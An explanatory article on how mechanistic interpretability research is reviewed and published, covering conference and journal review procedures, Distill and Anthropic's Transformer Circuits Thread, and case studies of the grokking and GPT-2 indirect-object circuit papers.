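# Peer review and conference venues for mechanistic interpretability papers

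## How machine learning papers are reviewed, and what mechanistic interpretability papers claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Developers design the training process, but the network's method of solving its task emerges from training, and in most cases nobody knows what that method is. Researchers in this field try to find out by analyzing the trained network's parts. Much of their early work appeared in blog posts, in the web journal Distill (which has since stopped publishing), and in preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Later they began submitting papers to the large machine learning conferences, where anonymous referees advise on which papers to accept, and from 2024 to the field's own workshops.

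In machine learning, conferences have the standing that journals have in most other sciences. The big general ones are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each has a main conference that is refereed and archival, meaning that it publishes the paper as the version of record. When ICLR explained its submission rules for 2027, it distinguished between a paper's correctness (whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims) and its significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important), both of which referees judge. The organizers call significance "entirely subjective" and correctness mostly objective, though they concede that verifying correctness can take a huge amount of work.

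### One paper's path through a main conference

According to ICLR's author guidelines for 2027, authors submit papers in September 2026, receive reviews on October 29 and learn the decision on December 9. They upload their papers to OpenReview, a website many machine learning venues use for reviewing. Authors leave their names off because the process is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not see who wrote the paper and authors do not see who reviewed it. The main text is limited to nine pages. Appendices can be any length, but reviewers need not read them. If a paper breaks the rules, for instance by revealing its authors, the organizers reject it before any reviewer sees it, which is called a desk rejection.

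A preprint under the authors' real names does not violate the anonymity rules. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook only forbids reviewers from searching for one. Anonymity is probably weak in a small field, where a result may have circulated for months before submission.

Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organizers then assign the papers. An ICLR paper typically gets three to five reviewers. Many of them are authors, since ICLR requires nearly every submission to supply a reviewer. One accepted paper at any of about two dozen venues, including robotics and computer vision conferences, is enough to qualify, so the people who review an interpretability paper may never have done interpretability research.

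Each reviewer writes a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses and some questions, and gives scores. For its 2026 conference, ICML asked reviewers to rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and to give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Scales differ between venues and years. ICLR in 2024 and 2025 allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a 6, the highest mark at ICML in 2026, was only a weak vote to accept.

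Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. At ICML, a 5 means that the reviewer knows the related work very well and checked the details carefully. A 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. A paper can therefore receive several favorable reviews from people who say they did not carefully check its details.

The authors then respond to the reviews in a rebuttal, under rules that differ by conference. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, with an extra page for new results. NeurIPS doesn't allow revisions at this stage. Authors may reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results, but the decision is still based on the original submission. ICML allows three rounds of up to 5,000 characters each, in which the authors reply, the reviewer follows up and the authors reply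 again. Reviewers may change their scores during the rebuttal stage.

An area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs all this and recommends a decision in a written meta-review. NeurIPS tells its area chairs to judge the quality of each review and not rely on the confidence rating, which "may be more a measure of personality". An area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, but must then give the authors a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs check the decisions to keep standards consistent.

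Conferences sort accepted papers into tiers. Most get a poster, which the authors present to visitors in a hall. A few get an oral, which is a talk to an audience, and some conferences have a spotlight tier between the two. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, an independent tally, lists 3,110 posters, 380 spotlights and 213 orals for ICLR 2025, out of 11,672 submissions, so about 2 percent of submissions became orals.

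Conferences also differ in how much of the review process they make public. ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper, including rejected ones, and any logged-in reader may comment under their own name while the discussion is open. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, but publish those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so ICLR has the fullest public record of disputed rejections.

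ICLR (2026), in a retrospective on that year's reviewing, counted 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or roughly four reviews per paper. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4 percent of all submissions but about 39 percent of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision. People comparing venues can easily confuse these two rates. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled in five years, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

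Scores from ICLR 2026 need special care. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and brought in new area chairs, who had to infer where each discussion would have ended.

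### Workshops, journals, preprints and forum posts

A workshop is a one-day specialist meeting attached to a conference, with its own organizers and its own call for papers. In its 2025 call for workshops, NeurIPS described them as informal places to discuss work in progress and build a community. It suggested that workshops take submissions by August 22 and required them to send out decisions by September 22. With only a month, review is lighter and usually doesn't include a long exchange between authors and reviewers. The standard of proof is also lower. NeurIPS mentions in passing in its 2026 reviewing guidelines that ideas in workshop papers may be only partially supported. However, workshop reviewers are more likely than main-conference reviewers to know the subject. Most workshops are non-archival, so authors can submit the same work to a main conference afterwards.

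*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions year-round and reviews them publicly on OpenReview, with at least three reviewers and an action editor serving as area chair. Unlike a conference's criteria, TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are limited to whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method is not novel enough. If the claims go beyond the evidence, authors can run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less is a useful option for interpretability papers, because their experiments are often sound but their summaries overstate the results.

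In 2024, TMLR reported accepting 69 percent of the papers it decided, or 51 percent if papers withdrawn by authors or desk-rejected by editors are counted. Conference-length papers took a median of 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS that year. These acceptance rates are well above ICLR's, but the gap is a poor measure of strictness because different authors send different papers to a journal that promises to ignore novelty. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, significant corrections after publication go into a marked section at the end of the paper, the full revision history stays visible, and retracted papers carry a notice. The journal gives a special certification to papers whose main purpose is to reproduce someone else's work, provided they add something beyond verification.

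Preprints go online without peer review. Moderators at arXiv, the server that most of the field uses, screen submissions but do not check whether the results hold. Conferences differ in how they treat preprints. In its guide for 2026 reviewers, ICLR noted that arXiv is not a peer-reviewed venue and excused authors from comparing their work with papers that exist only there. NeurIPS, in its 2026 handbook, treats preprints and published papers alike when it decides what counts as earlier work. Under the ICLR rule, authors could leave out a preprint that criticized their method without being penalized, and readers might not learn of the criticism.

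Posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers write, aren't refereed either. They can draw comments, sometimes within hours and sometimes from people who use the same methods every day, but no one is required to comment or to answer comments. If a post drew no criticism, it may be right, or no expert may have read it closely.

### What an interpretability paper claims

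Suppose a small network has learned modular addition, the kind of addition we use for hours on a clock. Given 9 and 5, it answers 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A researcher who studies the network's internals wants to say what specific parts do, for example, that one part holds the second number and another combines it with the first.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with 29 authors, describes two ways to arrive at such a statement. Researchers can break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does and then test it. Or they can start from a concept, such as "the second number", and search the network for something that corresponds to it. Both approaches face a demanding standard, because the survey defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to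 predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Mechanistic interpretability papers repeatedly use four kinds of evidence.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Suppose a network adds two numbers on a twelve-hour clock, which gives 144 possible pairs. The researcher records the activations at some layer for a hundred of them, trains the probe to predict the second number in each pair, and tests it on the other 44. If the probe is usually right, that layer contains information about the second number, but the network may not use it. As Sharkey and colleagues put it in a heading, probes detect correlations, not causes. A powerful enough probe could even learn to add 9 and 5 from a layer that only stores the two numbers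 separately, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had already computed the sum.

**Activation patching** tests whether a component of a network causally affects its answer. With a network that adds modulo 12, the researcher runs it on 9 + 5 and on 9 + 7, then repeats the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the answer changes from 2 to 4, the component carries information that affects the answer. If the answer stays at 2, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may be supplying the same information.

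A **circuit** is a small set of components that, according to the researcher, together carry out one behavior. In the clock network, it might consist of two components that read the two numbers, one that combines them and one that writes the answer. To support the claim, the researcher can switch off everything outside the circuit, often by fixing the other activations at their averages, and see whether the network still adds correctly. The researcher can also switch off the circuit itself and see whether the network loses the ability. Neither test establishes the role the researcher assigned to each component, so those roles have to be checked by further patching, one component at a time.

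The obvious components to study are single neurons, but they make awkward units. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small second network that takes an activation vector x, rewrites it as a long list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds from these an approximation x̂. In a common version, training minimizes

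‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers hope that each feature will then have one meaning, so that in the clock network a certain feature would be active only when the answer is 4. But the training objective doesn't measure whether features have a single meaning. A person or another language model labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it, and that label is a new claim that needs its own test.

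### Why such claims are hard to referee

When a paper reports a more accurate image classifier, a referee can compare its score on a standard set of labeled test images with that of a baseline, a simpler or older method. No such set of correct answers exists for the mechanism inside a trained network, and intuition is an unreliable guide to it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that solved modular addition with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. This is quite unlike the carrying a person might do, and researchers worked it out only in retrospect. They can test their tools on networks built to have a known mechanism, but success there does not guarantee that the tools will be right about a network nobody designed.

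Several explanations can also fit the same result. In the patching experiment above, the answer moved from 2 to 4. The component might hold the second number, which is the natural reading, or it might hold the finished sum, since 4 is also the answer to 9 + 7. Both runs had the same first number, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Patching from 3 + 7 would distinguish them, because the answer would become 4 (9 + 7) if the component holds the second number and 10 if it holds the sum. A referee has to notice that this second experiment is missing, which is easy with a clock but a good deal harder with a language model, because nobody can list all its possible inputs.

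The result also depends on what researchers measure. If the patch lowers the network's probability for 2 from 90 percent to 55 and raises its probability for 4 from 1 percent to 40, researchers who count how often the top answer changes will report no effect, while those who track probabilities will report a large one. Unless researchers report both measurements or justify using only one, readers cannot tell how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

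Conference reviewers have limited means to deal with any of this. Authors often put their control experiments in the appendix, which reviewers may skip. ICLR allowed its 2026 reviewers to ask for new experiments but told them to keep these requests limited in scope. A reviewer with a serious alternative explanation may need a whole study to test it, which would be a separate paper.

ICML and NeurIPS both tell reviewers that a paper can be original without a new method if it offers fresh insight into existing ones. In 2026 NeurIPS also let authors submit work under the heading "Negative Results", but it set a high bar for these papers and required the result to run counter to a popularly held understanding. A paper showing that a little-known finding is wrong might not qualify. TMLR has no such requirement.

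The field's published history can therefore show, as the rules cannot, whether reviewers, the authors themselves, or critics after publication caught the findings that turned out to be wrong or overstated. It can also show whether reviewers and area chairs rewarded careful evidence or mainly novelty when they chose among papers.

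## The journal Distill and the turn to self-publication

A small group of volunteer researchers launched Distill, a free online journal about machine learning, in 2017. They thought good explanations, interactive diagrams and visualizations helped other scientists but did little for their authors' careers, because many institutions didn't count web articles as real publications. If a peer-reviewed journal published such work, its authors could get academic credit. The format suited interpretability, where the evidence is often a set of pictures showing what a neuron responds to. Chris Olah, one of the editors, led much of the early work in interpretability.

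### How Distill reviewed articles

Authors kept their drafts on GitHub, a code-hosting website, and reviewers posted comments there as "issues", discussion threads attached to the draft. When Distill published an article, it made the whole record public, so readers could see what reviewers had objected to and what the authors had changed. Reviews of rejected articles stayed private unless the author chose to share them.

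A Distill editor took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and outside review then took another one to three months. After publication, any reader could open an issue, and Distill could display a serious one in the margin of the article if the authors didn't address it.

Distill's reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. Integrity meant that the high-level description had to match the results and that authors had to be open about weaknesses, so a reviewer could object to an overstated summary even when the experiments were sound. Distill also refused articles substantially similar to work formally published elsewhere, which meant authors had to choose between Distill and a main conference.

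The journal stayed tiny. Distill (2018) reported 12 papers after a little over a year, with more than a million readers in total and averaging 23 citations per paper. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists 13 papers for that year. A journal this size could set an example but was too small to handle peer review for a growing field.

### Two experiments with open criticism

In May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues released a much-discussed preprint about adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The group altered images to make a classifier mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They then gave each image the mistaken label and trained a new classifier only on these images. The new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs. The group concluded that the alterations contain real patterns that help predict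 the right label but that people cannot see.

Distill invited other researchers to test this and published six comments with the original authors' replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that some commenters spent weeks on replications and new experiments. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as skeptics but got the same result when they wrote their own code for the central experiment, and no attempted replication failed.

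The comments also narrowed the claim. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined whether faint traces of ordinary, visible patterns had slipped into the altered images. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the new classifier's 88 percent accuracy. Goh found no evidence of this effect in a second version of the experiment, where every dog got the same wrong label. There, leaked dog patterns would have lowered accuracy by teaching the classifier to call dogs cats. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented adversarial examples that taught a new classifier nothing useful about real images, so at least some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single classifier. The original authors accepted that these were "bugs" but argued that their thesis survived.

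This was much deeper scrutiny than a conference paper usually gets. But most papers have none of the preprint's advantages: it was already famous, its authors had released their code and data, and two Distill editors had recruited the commenters and managed the exchange.

The second experiment, the Circuits thread, began in March 2020. Its authors set out to study InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, one neuron or small circuit at a time. Each result was too small for a normal paper, so Distill published short articles as they were ready. It also invited critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research".

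The opening essay proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that meaningful circuits connect them, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. It conceded that its evidence for the last claim was anecdotal. A later article put one of the circuits to a demanding test. The authors worked out from the network's weights how the circuit detects curves, then built an artificial version by hand from that description. All nine pieces in the thread's index are articles rather than separate critiques, so the thread produced far less visible criticism than the discussion of adversarial examples did.

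### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that later became indefinite. The editors no longer believed that a journal changed how institutions judged unusual formats. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good web articles seriously wherever they appeared, while publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. They offered no data, but their view carries some weight because it meant giving up their own founding idea. They also thought the main obstacle to more such articles was the work involved. According to Distill's submission guide, an article often took more than 100 hours.

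Editors did much of that work. They spent 50 hours or more on some early submissions, redesigning diagrams and improving the writing, on top of their regular jobs. They then had to accept or reject papers by authors they had coached, which was hard on both sides. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the paper independently. Distill dropped its formal mentoring policy in 2018 because editors were overloaded, but each article still took significant work in 2021.

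Distill's editors wrote a sizable share of its articles, because few people had both the research and the design skills that the journal wanted, and many of those who did were its editors. Distill assigned an independent "acting editor" whenever an editor was an author. Critics still accused the journal of promoting its staff, and the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. Several volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed on conflicting goals and standards they could not meet.

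Most of these difficulties came from Distill's aim of improving scientific communication, and a journal that only checked evidence would have avoided many of them. TMLR, for example, doesn't ask its editors to redesign diagrams. Distill's closure is therefore weak evidence against peer review in general.

### Is informal review better?

Distill's editors expected most research to move to self-publication, with authors asking colleagues for comments before posting. They argued that in formal review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. In informal review, they wrote, authors can organize the process quickly, and reviewers are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper.

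The claim about speed is convincing, since formal review takes months and a colleague can read a draft in an afternoon. A colleague's comments are probably also more useful, because the author picks people who know the subject. But the editors conceded that formal review has other purposes. It can catch errors, spare readers from bad papers, give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask, and make rival groups answer each other's criticism. Anonymous review may also be fairer.

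Informal review does worst on the last three. A student without contacts cannot ask experts at several laboratories for reviews, and authors who choose their own reviewers can leave out their rivals. The editors replied only that journals probably also serve junior researchers and fairness poorly, and that they wanted to pursue those aims in better ways.

Distill's editors doubted that ordinary peer review catches errors well and proposed concentrating effort on important or controversial papers. Their discussion article supports this proposal, but because a journal organized the discussion, it does not show that self-published papers will get such attention.

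### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

In December 2021, Olah and others at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began publishing their research on their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It covers transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The site explained that the researchers would previously have submitted such articles to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus they would make websites instead.

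Several of the field's most influential papers appeared there and never went through a conference. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced much of the vocabulary researchers use to describe the insides of transformers. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Anthropic also published its main sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 and 2024 on the site, as well as two papers in March 2025 on tracing the steps of a language model's computation.

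No editor independent of the authors decides what appears on the site. Anthropic's researchers check one another's work, send drafts to people outside the company and sometimes publish the responses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) has one of the fullest sets of responses, with ten comments.

The paper is about small networks that have to store more features than they have room for. Such a network receives n numbers, compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the original list. The authors found that when most inputs are zero most of the time, the network stores extra features by letting them overlap, which they call superposition. In the smallest case, the network must store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number:

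h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

The network then rebuilds each feature as max(0, Wᵢh). Suppose the weights are 1 and −1. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, h is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is zero and x₂ is 0.5, it returns 0 and 0.5, which is also correct. But if both features are active at these values, h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both. Opposite weights therefore work well only if the features are rarely active together.

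Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the constant terms that such networks usually add, and found a solution the authors had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can both be about 1/√2. The network then returns the average of the two inputs for each feature, so inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 both come back as 0.65. The output no longer distinguishes the two features, but the errors are small. The authors replied that they hadn't realized this could happen without correlated features.

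Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reproduced every plot in two sections of the paper. Sachan also found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the network's activation function, the rule it applies to its outputs (here max(0, ·)). Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several other plots. Six of the ten comments reported replications, and none reported a failure. The replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code cannot explain the agreement.

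Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained a pattern that the authors had only observed. They had defined the share of a dimension that each feature occupies as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's weight vector and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. These shares added up to about m when the network packed its features efficiently. With weights of 1 and −1, for instance, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half of the one available dimension. Zhang showed that for evenly spread features, Dᵢ is roughly equal to a known quantity in matrix theory, the leverage score, which always adds up to the number of independent dimensions.

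Conference reviewers rarely check a paper this thoroughly. But the authors had invited comments from people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and some of the authors helped write two of the ten comments. The replications also confirmed only the toy networks' behavior, not the broader suggestion that large networks work the same way. A team at the AI safety company Conjecture trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features and recovered those features almost perfectly, but its first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

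### The thread in 2025 and 2026

The site now carries both long papers and short, informal updates. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) presented their findings in a September 2025 *Circuits Updates* post, under a notice that readers should treat them like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* post by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) has the same notice. Each post lists the team member who edited it. Anthropic called these updates monthly, but RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site, shows seven in 2025 and then none until May 2026.

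Outside replications often appear on other websites. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, tested the March 2025 tracing method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, and posted *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* on its own site.

For its largest paper of 2026, Anthropic went back to inviting commentary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared Claude with global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain in which most mental processing is unconscious and a small part becomes available to the whole brain for speech and deliberate reasoning. The team built the Jacobian lens, which estimates how much a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over many texts. The lens picked out a small set of representations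 that also held intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

Anthropic published the responses together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, discussed the draft with Anthropic in May and June, and the paper changed as a result. They objected that it had not shown information entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in people. Anthropic added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which early layers represented the ambiguity and later layers quickly settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in human working memory. A further analysis found that many of the 25 overlapped, leaving around six distinct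 ideas.

Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also reviewed an advance draft at Anthropic's request. In the published review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepted the central finding that models have a kind of working memory but was not convinced of all the details. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. Nanda also reported that their versions of the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, although Nanda had singled out both as persuasive when reading the paper. Nanda suggested that their own mistakes or the weaker model might explain the failures.

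### Can self-published papers avoid hostile referees?

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel, who was not among the invited commentators, complained in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the paper would probably never be peer reviewed and that research and press releases were becoming harder to tell apart. He argued that the paper was too long for critics to answer promptly and did not give enough detail for a full replication, while the company's publicity shaped what people believed in the meantime.

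Hoel also had a scientific objection to one plot in the paper, which shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers falling into three sharp blocks, with the supposed workspace in the middle. He pointed to someone else's analysis of open models, which used Anthropic's code and found no such clean division. Nanda's replication partly supports this, since the blocks in Qwen were similar but less distinct, and the middle one looked like two or three overlapping bands. The paper acknowledged that the transition was more gradual in some models and that showing only a sample of the layers exaggerated its sharpness.

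Defenders of self-publication can reply that criticism came quickly anyway. Anthropic had released code for the lens, so anyone could test it without permission. A conference might not have reviewed the paper any better. Most of its more than 80 figures would have had to go into an appendix that ICLR's reviewers may skip, and those reviewers might have known little about either interpretability or neuroscience.

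The reply is convincing about speed and expertise, but it does not answer the complaint about hostile referees. Anthropic chose its official commentators, and it has no obligation to answer anyone else. An area chair could have refused to accept the paper until it included the three-block plot for the other Claude models. Hoel and Nanda could not require this, and they could not make the plot themselves because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

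## Two early circuit papers at ICLR 2023

ICLR accepted two early circuit papers for 2023 and required changes to one of them. "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" began as a forum post about a tiny network that does modular addition. "Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" explained how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence.

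Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the addition paper and helped with the other paper's rebuttal, later described the two as jointly the first mechanistic interpretability work at a top conference. Others would count earlier papers. The GPT-2 paper cites a NeurIPS 2021 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on causal explanations of neural networks, and NeurIPS 2020 work by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who intervened on parts of language models to study gender bias. Its main technique generalizes the one Vig and colleagues used. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the GPT-2 result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

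### How a small network adds on a clock

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (August 2022), Nanda and Lieberum tried to explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly starts to get those right too.

The main network in "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" added two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so it had 12,769 possible inputs. It was trained on 30 percent of them. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the rest approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

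Nanda worked out that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The method can be followed by hand on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network would represent 9 as 270° and 5 as 150°, and store the cosine and sine of each:

cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1, cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

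cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (0)(−0.87) − (−1)(0.5) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1)(−0.87) + (0)(0.5) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. The angles add up to 420°, but sines and cosines repeat after a full turn, so the network doesn't need a separate step for the modulo.

The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(a + b − c), which it can compute from the values it already has, and chooses the highest. The correct answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbors, 1 and 3, are 30° away and score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The gap between 2 and its neighbors is small, and it would be smaller with 113 numbers on the dial, where the neighbors would score 0.998.

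The network widens the gap between the correct answer and its rivals by repeating the calculation at several speeds, or frequencies. Suppose it adds a second clock that runs five times as fast, so that each hour is 150°. The neighboring answers score −0.87 on this clock, which cancels their 0.87 on the first. The correct answer, 2, has a total score of 2, and its closest rivals, 0 and 4, each have a total score of 1. Nanda's network used five frequencies.

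In the post's comments, a user named dsj argued that the sudden improvement was an artifact of the training algorithm, then withdrew the argument in January 2023 after finding a false assumption in it. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how to distinguish two of the post's explanations for how such a circuit starts to form, and Nanda conceded that the evidence was fairly weak.

### From blog post to spotlight

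Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators refused it, saying it was a blog post, which arXiv does not accept. They did not address whether the results were right. In the discussion that followed, other researchers blamed the formatting, and one had heard that an arXiv moderator thought well of the analysis. Nanda also reported paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use.

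The conference version had three new co-authors, two of them, Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, from the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, kept the algorithm and most of the evidence from the post. According to the paper's statement of who did what, the co-authors made these additions:

- Chan examined how far the results held in other small networks, with different random starting points, architectures, prime numbers and training penalties. Jess Smith ran related experiments. The post had admitted that Nanda had looked at several networks "but not exhaustively".
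- Chan added a measure of how strongly the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies.
- Steinhardt suggested presenting the results as "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly while the network's visible performance stays flat.

The two main progress measures came from Nanda. Restricted loss is the network's error when researchers keep only the five key frequencies in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training data when they remove only those frequencies. The removal should barely affect a network that has only memorized its examples, so a rise in excluded loss means that the network has begun to rely on the trigonometric method.

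With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized solution, and the network's error on new sums suddenly dropped.

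The paper supported the algorithm with unusually strong tests. When the researchers removed every component of the output except the five key frequencies, the network's loss fell by 70 percent. They could describe the last step of the calculation with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they deleted only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. Because the network was so small, they could also test every possible input.

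ICLR made the paper a spotlight. In a later comment on the original post, Nanda wrote that the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but gave most of the credit to Chan. Nanda regretted that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix, and guessed that the academic paper accounted for less than half of the project's effect in drawing people into the field. Nanda thought that its popularity on Twitter mattered more. By this account, much of the improvement came from a skilled co-author preparing the work for referees, rather than from the referees' comments.

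The reviewers also let at least one overstatement through. Nanda and colleagues said in the published abstract that their result demonstrated "that it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". Nanda has since acknowledged that some details of even this network remained unexplained. For example, the paper's formula for single neurons explained more than 85 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity, the paper's own threshold, for only 433 of the 512 neurons.

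The central finding has lasted. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also notes as a limitation that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had likewise written that they could not predict when a jump would occur. Researchers separately disputed whether networks that learn other kinds of arithmetic use a similar method.

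### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an existing language model rather than one built for the study. Four of the five authors worked only at Redwood Research, and the fifth, Steinhardt, was also at Berkeley. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", for which the natural next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

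GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by d, then "Mary" is e^d times as probable. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

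The team looked for the cause among the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. They developed path patching, a version of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only certain later parts of the model. If the logit difference fell, that route carried information the model needed. They started from the model's output and worked backward one step at a time.

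"Interpretability in the Wild" explains the model's behavior as a three-step procedure in which the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. The paper assigns 26 attention heads to seven classes.

| Class of heads | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about each word to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
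| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers favor |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers fail |

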